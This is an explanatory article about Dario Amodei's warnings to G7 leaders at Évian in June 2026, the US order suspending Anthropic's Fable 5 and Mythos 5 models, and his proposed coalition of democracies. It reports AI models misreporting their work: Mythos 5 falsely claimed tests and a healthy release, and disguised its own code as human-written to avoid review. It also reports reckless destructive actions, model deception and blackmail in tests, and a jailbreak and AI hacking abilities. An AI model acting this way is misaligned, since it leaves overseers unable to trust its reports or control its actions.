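# Amodei's warnings to G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026, and how far Altman backed them

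## The Évian lunch and the order that shut off Anthropic's models

On 17 June 2026 the heads of the leading American-owned AI developers had lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian-les-Bains, France. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the leaders that democracies had to act together to keep the most advanced AI out of hostile hands. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's main competitor, supported the appeal for unity but asked governments to build something different. Five days before the lunch, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners' access to its two newest models, which shut out the citizens of every country represented at the lunch except the United States.

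### The summit and its guests

The G7, or Group of Seven, consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. France launched it in 1975 in response to the first oil crisis, and the French Foreign Ministry, in *G7* (2026), describes it as a "dialogue framework". It cannot make law. The leaders issue joint statements, and each government decides how far to carry them out. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, put the members' compliance with earlier summit commitments on AI and quantum computing at 74%, with the United States at 76%. This record suggests that a promise made at Évian would have had some effect, though it would not have bound any company or government.

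The leaders made no formal promise about frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable AI models at a given time. At the close of the summit, its host, the French president Emmanuel Macron (2026), listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). One dealt with children's safety online, but none dealt with frontier models, which Macron left to a meeting of ministers in September.

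The summit ran from 15 to 17 June. The G7 Research Group's *Program for the 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026) lists a working lunch titled "Ensuring a safe, fast and efficient deployment of artificial intelligence" at 12:30 on the final day, with the summit closing two hours later. Kirton counts the lunch as only the second time that G7 leaders had met business people in a formal summit session, after a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

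Macron said that all the G7 leaders took part, along with the leaders of the partner countries Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. Axios reported in *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) that Donald Trump brought Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick's presence mattered more than most people's because his department had sent Anthropic the order.

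Reports differ on how many executives attended. POLITICO, in *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), counted eleven chief executives, Macron spoke of "around a dozen" technology leaders, and an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) had "more than a dozen AI bosses". Twelve have been named. Altman and Amodei were joined by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. Smaller firms from the other member countries sent Arthur Mensch (Mistral, France), Aidan Gomez (Cohere, Canada), Robin Rombach (Black Forest Labs, Germany), Ren Ito (Sakana AI, Japan), Victor Riparbelli (Synthesia, United Kingdom) and the head of Italy's Domyn. The twelfth, Pratyush Kumar of India's Sarvam AI, appears on an advance list carried by Euronext, which warned that the list was incomplete. Wang is Meta's chief AI officer rather than its chief executive,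 which may explain part of the disagreement.

Photographs show Altman at Trump's right and Hassabis at his left. Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, sat on Altman's other side. Macron sat across the table between Amodei and Benioff, so Amodei faced Trump, whose administration had just shut off his products. Axios, in *New global order*, took the seating as a sign that AI companies now ranked with states. An OpenAI official told Semafor that Altman was the first of the chief executives to speak. Altman had also met separately with many of the heads of state.

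### The June directive

The order that overshadowed the lunch concerned two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released eight days before the lunch. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported the launch on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 went at first to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, while Fable 5 was for paying customers generally. *Behold Mythos!*, a digest from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 had classifiers, automatic filters meant to catch dangerous uses, and that Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic had at first thought Mythos too dangerous to release, and Kirton wrote that the model had shocked every G7 leader by showing how vulnerable their countries' computer defences were.

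The government's letter arrived on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the government cited national security authorities and told the company to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive was an export control, a rule that restricts foreigners' access to sensitive goods and know-how. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it an escalation in the use of such controls on frontier models. Kirton described it as an executive order signed by Trump, but that seems to be a mistake, since a US official confirmed to Bloomberg, for *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping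 US Order* (2026), that the letter came from the Commerce Department.

Nothing in the order required Anthropic to cut off Americans, as the digital-policy project CADE pointed out in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic nevertheless switched both models off for every customer, saying only that it had to "ensure compliance". Its other models stayed available. Anthropic probably had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals. A company can block connections from France, but that does not exclude a French citizen working in Chicago, and people do not normally show a passport to subscribe to a chatbot. Without controls to establish who its users were, the only sure way to keep foreigners off Fable 5 was to let nobody use it. Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they needed such controls.

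The letter gave no specifics about the danger, but Anthropic inferred that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The company said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. The company wrote that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one with the same level of ability.

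Anthropic's defence relied heavily on the distinction between narrow jailbreaks, which extract some forbidden help in particular circumstances, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. The company did not promise that none existed, and thought somebody would probably find one eventually. It had prepared for this by trying to ensure that only narrow jailbreaks could be found with little effort, by monitoring use of the model, and by keeping customers' data for thirty days so that it could investigate attacks.

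That concession left a dispute over how serious a flaw must be to justify a recall. Anthropic could accept that someone had bypassed a safeguard and still deny that this was reason to recall a product that, by its own count, had reached hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would essentially halt new releases by all frontier model developers. It also objected to the procedure. It said the government should have the power to block unsafe models, but under a statutory process that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, and it found none of those qualities in the letter.

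These are serious objections, but they come from the company that the order hurt, and it had incomplete information. The government had presented its evidence only verbally, and Anthropic examined a written report that it *believed* was the basis of the order. If officials had more damaging evidence, the company's rebuttal would not address it. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and complied. When the leaders met on 17 June, both models were still off, under a ban that the news agency AFP was already describing as temporary.

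### Why Amodei and Altman count as rivals

Amodei and Altman were once colleagues at OpenAI. Amodei's host at a Council on Foreign Relations event recalled that he had been vice president of research there and had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. Amodei left at the end of 2020 and the following year founded Anthropic, now OpenAI's closest competitor, with other former OpenAI staff.

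By June 2026 the two companies were competing for the same customers and preparing to seek money from the same investors. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, according to the AI news site AICV (2026), which also reported that a recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion, above the $852 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI in March. Constantin (2026) wrote in *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* that two of the three laboratories were racing towards landmark listings. (Anthropic priced its shares in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Fortune reported.) POLITICO found "major tensions between companies" in the background of the lunch, and Fortune (2026) called Altman Amodei's "archrival". Some of this rivalry shows in Anthropic's protest of 12 June. The only competing product it named was OpenAI's GPT-5.5,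 which implied that if that level of ability justified a recall, GPT-5.5 should be recalled too. Altman thus had little commercial reason to help Amodei at Évian, although an order that could switch off Anthropic's best models overnight was a precedent for switching off his.

### Where the quotations come from

The lunch was closed to the press, so everything publicly known about the speeches came from attendees or their companies.

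Amodei's best-known words, his plea to "resist the temptation to splinter", come from a Financial Times report that cited people familiar with the discussions. That report is also the source of the statement that Altman supported him. National Technology News, in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei tells G7 to ‘resist temptation to splinter’ over AI*, summarised it, as did Fortune and South Korea's Financial News (2026), but none of them added new sources. The English text of Financial News changes the phrase to the temptation "of fragmentation", presumably because somebody translated it into Korean and back.

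POLITICO based its own account on interviews and readouts with five people who attended and on detailed notes that one participant shared. Such accounts are good evidence of the general course of a conversation but weaker evidence of its details. For example, reports of whether the June directive came up seem to conflict. Mensch told POLITICO on the record that nobody had addressed the suspension of Anthropic's models "head-on", but the Financial Times' unnamed sources said India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had expressed concern about that decision. Both may be right if Modi spoke about his country's need for access without mentioning the order, but a reader cannot tell from the paraphrase.

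Altman's words are better sourced. AFP quoted him from excerpts released by OpenAI, in a report The Star published as *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). The excerpts are very reliable for his wording but much less reliable as a guide to everything he said, because OpenAI chose which passages to publish and may have left out praise for Anthropic or criticism of the White House.

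OpenAI also briefed reporters after the lunch. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, described a "coalescing" of governments and companies around Altman's idea of a forum for setting standards. An unnamed OpenAI official told Semafor that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had likened such a forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments created after the financial crisis and Carney once chaired. Axios asked the other companies what had happened in the room and got no immediate reply. Much of the early reporting on how the leaders received Altman's idea thus came from his own staff. Macron confirmed part of this account at his press conference, where he too spoke of broad consensus on a platform for common standards. Gomez was more guarded, telling the Associated Press, "I think the consensus was we need something."

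Axios said it had confirmed key remarks by Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, but did not explain how. That gives some independent support to the Financial Times' quotation. The record is lopsided, however, with the Axios article quoting about a hundred words of Altman's speech and five words of Amodei's.

Macron, Mensch, Gomez and Riparbelli spoke to reporters under their own names, but they talked about the meeting as a whole or their own positions, and none of them quoted Amodei. Nor do any of these reports draw on a text of his remarks from Anthropic. Most of his case is therefore known only through people who described it to journalists, while Altman's is available in his own sentences, which his company selected.

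## The dangers Amodei described to the leaders

According to accounts pieced together by reporters, Amodei warned that AI was creating risks of cyberattack and bioterrorism, as well as risks in intelligence work. He also said that on its current course AI could become the dominant source of a nation's economic and military power, and that models better than humans at everything were one to two years away.

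The sourcing for these statements is uneven. CNBC's Kai Nicol-Schwarz (2026) cited one unnamed person who said Amodei asked countries to cooperate against the risk of AI in "cyber, bioterrorism and areas of intelligence". The Financial Times had its own sources for part of that list, and reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all warned of biological terrorism and cyber threats if the democracies failed to cooperate under US leadership, according to *Anthropic CEO Tells G7 Leaders to Resist the Temptation of AI Fragmentation* (Financial News, 2026). The statement about national power and the one-to-two-year forecast come from *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* (Sky News, 2026), in which Manthorpe cited people familiar with the talks. Manthorpe also listed nuclear risks and warfare, but as concerns of all three executives, so it is unclear whether Amodei raised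 them himself.

Some retellings presented the list of dangers more firmly than the evidence supports. Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) said that Amodei had described cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence as "the most serious risk categories". CNBC reported no such ranking, and neither did The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which drew on the same CNBC story.

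Amodei's essays supply the reasoning that these fragments lack. On 10 June, a week before the lunch, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was "likely to be the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation". That is so close to Manthorpe's paraphrase that Amodei was probably drawing on the essay when he spoke. He had set out his fears at greater length in January in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which sorted the dangers of AI into five categories. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2026) described it as a 20,000-word warning. Neither essay establishes what he told the leaders.

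### Cyberattacks

The leaders had most reason to believe the warning about cyberattacks, because Anthropic had already demonstrated the danger with one of its own products. Software contains many flaws that its makers do not know about, which security researchers call zero-days. To use one, an attacker must find it and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Automated tools have searched for flaws for decades, but writing a working exploit always slowed attackers down, as Help Net Security explained in *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*.

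Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, could do both. In April 2026 Anthropic's security researchers reported that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. The oldest bug it found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Anthropic said it had used the model to identify thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, many of them critical. By May, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei was speaking of almost 300 in Firefox and probably tens of thousands that the company had not yet made public.

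These numbers came from a company with a product to sell, and a dangerous ability can make that product look impressive. But there was some outside confirmation. Fortune noted that in British government tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed almost as well as Mythos at running a cyberattack from start to finish. This supports Amodei's claim that the ability was real. It also means that keeping Mythos away from attackers would not be enough to contain the danger.

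Amodei guessed in May that rival laboratories were one to three months behind Anthropic and that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind", which left defenders about that long to repair their software. Anthropic thought defenders had a good chance, since a model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. But a repair protects only the people who install it. Nine days before the lunch, Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that much real-world harm comes from N-days, flaws that are already public but that many users have not yet patched. The patch even helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. If a model does this comparison quickly, a hospital that updates its machines once a month may be attacked before it installs the patch.

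The release of Mythos 5 in June did not change this picture much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 was only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. Filters on Fable 5 passed any request that looked like hacking to an older, weaker model. Anthropic had set them so cautiously that they sometimes caught harmless requests too.

Tests like these show what a model can do, but they are weaker evidence of what attackers will do with it. Amodei wrote in January that AI-led attacks had already happened, some of them on a large scale and for state-sponsored espionage, and he expected AI to become the main means of carrying out cyberattacks. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, so the leaders could not judge from its discoveries how much damage criminals would do with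 an equally capable model.

### Bioterrorism

Amodei considers biology a more dangerous field than cybersecurity. He argued in January that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and that defenders have some hope of keeping up with them. A pathogen spreads on its own while governments are still organising detection and vaccines.

Amodei argued that releasing a plague takes both great skill and a wish to kill at random, and that few people have both. Someone with a doctorate in molecular biology probably has a promising career, a stable temperament and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may have the motive but cannot build the weapon. Amodei feared that a capable model would give the loner the expert's skill. A chatbot disclosing a secret fact worried him less than one coaching an ordinary person through weeks or months of difficult work, correcting mistakes as technical support would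 for a customer with a broken computer.

Amodei answered several objections from sceptics in the essay. They had said that everything a model could tell a terrorist was already on Google. He replied that practical know-how and certain key steps were not, and that by the end of 2023 models were giving help that a search engine could not. When they then said that models offered only theory, he cited Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Others thought it better to police the companies that make genetic material to order. Amodei supported compulsory screening of orders but noted that the United States did not require it, and he cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

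The objection Amodei took most seriously was that people who could use a model in this way might not want to. The process takes months, may infect the attacker, and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent men. Amodei conceded that, with luck, no one would try. But he thought these deterrents were weak protection, because some terrorists are patient and a single attack could kill millions.

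Anthropic's tests in 2026 do not settle this dispute in Amodei's favour. The company uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can help expert-backed teams to make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

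In April, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview by asking people with biology doctorates to construct catastrophic scenarios, then had the plans assessed for feasibility. Neither the participants nor the model working alone produced a plan without critical flaws, while experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. Specialists who probed the model found that it was good at combining published knowledge but poor at telling workable plans from unworkable ones, and that it tended to over-engineer. The model helped people write better laboratory protocols for a difficult virus that scientists had already described, but it was worse than two older Claude models at designing orders that would get past a gene supplier's screening.

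By June the company treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model remained below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without its safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

That is a different attacker from the loner in Amodei's essay. Anthropic called Mythos Preview a force-multiplier of existing capabilities, which means it would do little for someone who has almost none. The lower threshold concerns people with modest training, but in April the company had found it "hard to be confident" whether a model passes it. The trials also graded plans on paper, and Anthropic acknowledged that turning this help into a real weapon depends partly on hands-on laboratory skill, which the trials could not measure well. When Amodei spoke to the leaders, he therefore had reasonable evidence that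 AI could help a competent terrorist organisation, but his fear about the unskilled individual depended more on models continuing to improve.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes safeguards that still prevent general users from getting help with certain biology and cyber tasks. Mythos 5.2, its successor, is available only to vetted organisations for the same reason, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. These precautions show how seriously the company takes the risk, but not how large the risk is.

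### Intelligence, war and national power

It is unclear what Amodei meant by "areas of intelligence", because CNBC's phrase fits two topics in his June essay. He discussed the danger that a hostile state's spies and analysts could use AI to collect and interpret secrets. He also proposed a remedy, which was for the intelligence agencies of friendly countries to work together against terrorists who misuse AI.

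An autocrat today needs many people to watch the population and carry out his orders, and some of them may refuse. Amodei argued in January that a powerful AI could interpret the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Swarms of armed drones could then act on that list without any soldier having to agree. The government could also use AI against other countries, to break into an enemy's computers or to advise its leader on strategy as what Amodei called a "virtual Bismarck".

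Some of these dangers had begun to appear. Besides the state-sponsored espionage, Amodei pointed in January to the war in Ukraine, which had made drones central to fighting, though they were not fully autonomous. The unbeatable drone swarm and the total surveillance state were still predictions. There is even less information on nuclear weapons. In the January essay, he mentioned nuclear technology as one of several fields to which his reasoning about biology also applied.

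Amodei's larger claim to the leaders, as Manthorpe reported it, was that AI could be the dominant source of countries' wealth and strength if the current trajectory continued. In the June essay he explained this with a thought experiment about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A company that has trained a model can run millions of copies at once. A nation with 100 million copies, each cleverer than a Nobel laureate, could assign ten million each to military strategy, making drones and weapons research, and still have 70 million left. Amodei thought a country even three years behind might be like an army with medieval swords facing US Marines of the Second World War.

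The comparison is hard to reconcile with his estimate in May that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind. That lead would have to grow, or matter much more than it does today, to give one side the advantage he described. Amodei had a reason to expect this. AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought that within a year or two models might be able to build their successors without human help, which could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. But in June Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was still much worse at AI research than the company's own engineers. METR, which measures what AI models can do, tested it separately and reached a consistent conclusion.

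A second difficulty is that even ten million geniuses in a data centre would need factories, metal and electricity to build the drones they design. Amodei's definition of powerful AI allows for this, since he noted that the physical world might limit its speed. He also expected AI to speed up manufacturing and robotics, which is plausible, but the military advantage would still arrive later than the intelligence behind it.

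The claim was uncomfortable for most of the people at the table, even if it was only half right. Manthorpe observed that all the leading AI companies are ultimately American, including London-based DeepMind, which Google owns. Amodei was telling Macron, Starmer and the others that the main source of national power might soon be something their countries did not have. Washington had shown a few days earlier that it could withhold the technology.

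### Better than humans at everything

The forecast Manthorpe reported, that models would be better than humans at everything in one to two years, is bolder than anything Amodei wrote in the two essays. In January he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but could also be considerably further off. He gave it "a decent chance" of coming that soon and a very strong chance of coming within the next few years. In June he wrote that it was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. These laws describe how models have been observed to improve as developers train them with more computing power. He also defined powerful AI more narrowly than "everything", as a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to do any work that a person can do at a computer. Either Amodei or the people who described his lunch speech may have dropped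 these qualifications.

Altman's forecast sounds similar. He told the leaders to expect "systems with astonishing power" within another year or two, but this would be hard to disprove, since people may disagree about what counts as astonishing. Hassabis spoke of three to five years, though Manthorpe did not say what Hassabis expected by then. If he meant the same event as Amodei, he was giving governments two or three times as long to prepare. He considered it no less important. According to Axios, he said that people looking back in ten or twenty years would see that they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", the point at which, in some theories, AI begins to transform the world faster than humans can follow. The three men therefore agreed that governments had to hurry, but did not clearly agree on how long governments had.

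Amodei wrote in June that in only four years, models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. But Anthropic's system card lists ways in which Mythos 5 fell short of human researchers, including failures for which a company would fire even a skilled programmer who repeated them regularly. In one case it reported a software release as healthy without checking properly. In another it said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not, and once it tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review.

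The earlier end of Amodei's range is June 2027, so the forecast is not yet due. In September Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the successors of the two June models, were better at coding, office work and reasoning about new problems in mathematics and science. Amodei's definition of powerful AI covers these fields. But "everything" would also have to include checking one's own work and reporting it honestly, and improvement in mathematics does not guarantee improvement in either.

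### What the accounts leave out

In January, Amodei named five kinds of danger: AI systems that escape human control, terrorists and other destructive users, people who use AI to seize power, economic disruption, and the unpredictable side effects of rapid change. His reported remarks at Évian covered terrorists and part of the concern about power, but little or none of the rest.

Manthorpe wrote that jobs and inequality "were barely mentioned" by the three executives, though Amodei had devoted a whole section to them in the essay he had published a week earlier. He warned there that the economy might get stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", and proposed wage insurance, incentives for employers to keep their staff and, if necessary, long-term income support. The accounts of the meeting also don't mention him repeating the essay's warning that neither governments nor companies could safely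 have full control of such systems. He had written that democratic governments might turn autonomous weapons on their own citizens. Altman was the one who spoke about the concentration of power at the meeting.

The larger omission is loss of control, the possibility that an AI system pursues its own aims and people cannot stop it. The accounts by CNBC, Sky News and Axios, and summaries of the Financial Times' report, do not mention Amodei raising it. He may have done so, because little of his speech is on record. But he had put this danger first in January, and a week before the lunch he had listed it among four that governments should require companies to test for.

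Amodei does not think that disaster is inevitable. In a January essay he rejected the argument that training will necessarily teach AI systems to seek power, which he considered too neat because real models are messy. But he worried that because developers grow models more than they build them, some of the resulting strange behaviour could be persistent and destructive. He cited tests in which models had deceived people, blackmailed them and cheated. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought this too mild. He complained that Amodei had played down the central danger by calling it "autonomy risks", and had assumed that AI would more or less stop improving once it reached the level of the data-centre geniuses.

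Anthropic's own findings in June may help explain why Amodei would have chosen other examples for an audience of politicians. The company judged that Mythos 5 posed a very low risk from misalignment, meaning action against its developers' intentions. The model did sometimes take reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task, and researchers who examined its internal workings found signs that it recognised these actions as transgressions. That is troubling, but it is harder to explain to politicians over lunch than security flaws in every major web browser. Amodei also wrote in his June essay that cyber risks were already here, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind".

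By September Amodei was speaking publicly about the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He gave those risks as the reason for his appeal to the industry on 12 September, reported in Euronews' *Anthropic CEO calls on AI firms to slow down pace of developement* (2026). In an interview that weekend, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he spoke of risks for humanity as a whole and said, "We need to slow down."

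## Amodei's case for a US-led coalition of democracies

To address these dangers, Amodei wanted a US-led coalition of democracies to jointly control access to frontier AI and its hardware. National Technology News, summarising the Financial Times, reported that he urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over the rollout of advanced models. He also said he sympathised with countries' efforts to keep AI out of the wrong hands, but that democratic nations should come together.

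He was probably thinking of the June directive, whose aim he shared. If so, he was objecting that one democracy had pursued that aim at the expense of all the others.

Nusca (2026), in *AI chiefs call for regulation collaboration at the G7 summit*, took "splinter" as a warning about regulation, while Axios explained that Amodei meant democracies uniting against authoritarian governments. Axios's reading fits better with the essay Amodei had published a week before, in which common regulation was only one of the things democracies would share.

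### The terms

Nicol-Schwarz gave the fullest account of the proposal, relying mostly on one unnamed person. That person said Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, which means letting only approved countries, firms or users run them, on stated conditions. The person said Amodei also wanted trade in chips and critical components that excluded China, and joint work on the risks he had described. Two people told CNBC that he wanted the United States to take the lead. Anthropic declined to comment.

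In his June essay, Amodei wanted coalition members to share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and to work together to deny them to adversaries. Quartz described only the second part of this trade proposal, as coordinated limits on chip exports to China. Amodei called two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step, and wanted allied democracies to consider similar laws.

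The essay's proposals went well beyond chips. Members would adopt compatible safety standards, so that a company would not have to satisfy a different regulator in every country. They might harmonise their approval of new medicines and help each other if AI caused an employment crisis. They would also defend each other and jointly ensure they had enough AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and secure computing capacity. Amodei wanted to begin with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries willing to meet the coalition's standards. The benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion would grow steadily until, ideally, the whole world had joined.

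### From the "entente" to Évian

The plan is a later version of the "entente strategy" that Amodei described in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing the supply chain, expanding quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to achieve military superiority (the stick) and offer more and more countries a share in the benefits of AI in exchange for their support (the carrot). Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other nations civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, even the coalition's worst enemies would be better off if they stopped competing and took the same bargain.

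He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. He called all this his "current guess" and expected it to be very difficult.

Over the next two years he argued mostly for keeping advanced chips from China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at a lower cost, and some people concluded that US controls on chip exports had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that the controls now mattered more. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could get the chips, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and money to military uses. If it couldn't, the world would be "unipolar" for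 at least a while, with only the United States and its allies having such systems. Since AI can help build better AI, that temporary lead might become a lasting one. 404 Media objected that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one "aren't really the only choices available to us".

Amodei insisted that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, only military dominance. But his language had hardened by January 2026, when he wrote that nobody should sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He likened such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

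Amodei had spent years asking democracies to withhold technology from autocracies. At Évian he had to shift his emphasis and ask them not to withhold it from each other, which probably explains why structured access was on his list. The coalition plan in his June essay covers chip sharing in some detail but barely addresses who may use the models, a subject that became urgent two days after he published it. He was also more explicit about American leadership at the lunch. The essay had described "coordination among sovereign states" without naming a leader. However, CNBC's sources may have made his position on American leadership sound more explicit than it was, because they were describing his proposal together with a similar one from Hassabis.

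### The argument and its evidence

Amodei never laid out his case as a formal argument, but his essays and reported remarks amount to this:

1. A country that leads in AI will gain great military and economic power over countries that lag behind.
2. The democracies lead now, but by a margin small enough to lose.
3. They will lose it if each acts alone, because none of them controls everything that AI requires.
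4. The world is safer if democracies hold this power than if autocracies do.

Therefore democracies should pool their access to chips and models, and deny it to their adversaries, above all China.

The claim about power is mostly a forecast, though *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, gives some present evidence for it. The paper reported that the Chinese army was already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It added that if a Chinese laboratory had built the equivalent of Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have had first use of its hacking abilities. Governments clearly have reason to care who is ahead, but neither example shows whether a lead of several months would decide a conflict.

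There is better evidence that democracies are ahead. Anthropic cited an analysis that found Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much total computing power as its American competitor Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Yet Anthropic estimated that the best American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. If computing power matters as much as Amodei thinks, such a wide gap in chips should have produced a longer lead.

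Anthropic's explanation was that Chinese laboratories were getting round the controls. Federal prosecutors had charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. US law did not then prevent this because it covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Chinese laboratories had also opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic thought the democracies might secure a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028 if governments closed these routes.

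Another possible explanation is that good engineering can make up for missing chips. Amodei conceded in 2025 that DeepSeek's engineers had made genuine innovations. But he argued that every laboratory would soon copy them and spend the savings on larger models, so the side with more chips would still lead. Anthropic's paper added that laboratories need computing power to discover such savings. This argument is plausible, but nobody could test the forecast of a two-year lead while the loopholes remained open.

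Chipmaking shows most clearly why the allies need each other. The most advanced chips depend on companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. China cannot make competitive chips in quantity partly because it lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes to print the finest circuits. An American ban would achieve much less if the Dutch government let ASML sell these machines to China. The G7 was an imperfect audience for this argument because Macron's list of participants included the leader of South Korea but not those of Taiwan or the Netherlands.

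The case for acting together is weaker for the models themselves, since Washington could withhold them without anyone's help. The risk is that allies who cannot count on American models will invest elsewhere. Carney had already told reporters that the June directive showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). But a good Canadian or French model would not give China the lead. China would gain if the allies bought Chinese systems, though in its pessimistic scenario for 2028 Anthropic expected those systems to find customers mainly in poorer countries.

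Whether the world is safer with democracies ahead in AI is largely a moral and political judgement. Current Affairs was not quite fair to call Amodei's view "shockingly simplistic", a story of good democracies that must stop bad autocracies. In January he ranked democracies second only to the Chinese Communist Party among those he feared might misuse AI to seize power. He compared them to an immune system, which protects the body but can also turn on it. In June he made rejecting AI-powered repression a condition of joining the coalition, but he did not explain who would enforce that condition against the coalition's most powerful member.

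### Washington as leader

The Next Web pointed out that Amodei was asking for leadership from the government that had forced his best products offline five days earlier. That government was also doing nearly the reverse of what his coalition required. It was keeping new models from its allies, yet it allowed American companies to sell AI chips to China, according to *The AI Arms Race*, a February 2026 opinion article in RealClearPolicy that approved of the sales. Amodei wanted the president to lead the exclusion of China, but the president had relaxed it, although the most capable chips remained under tight control.

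The best reply is that no other country could have led the coalition, which would have had little to share without American laboratories and chip designers. Amodei's position was also consistent. In his protest of 12 June, he had accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected to the way the US government did it. If the allies had already agreed on who could use frontier models and on what conditions, Washington might have dealt with its worries about Fable 5 without shutting out every foreigner.

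That would help only if the agreement bound the United States. In his June essay, Amodei promised that each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs". This would reassure a French president who feared taking orders from Washington, but it would also let an American president send another letter like the one of 12 June.

### Shutting China out

Amodei's case for excluding China is about timing. He wrote in January that China was several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that someone would very likely build powerful AI within those years. On this reasoning, export controls need to last only until the democracies have a secure lead.

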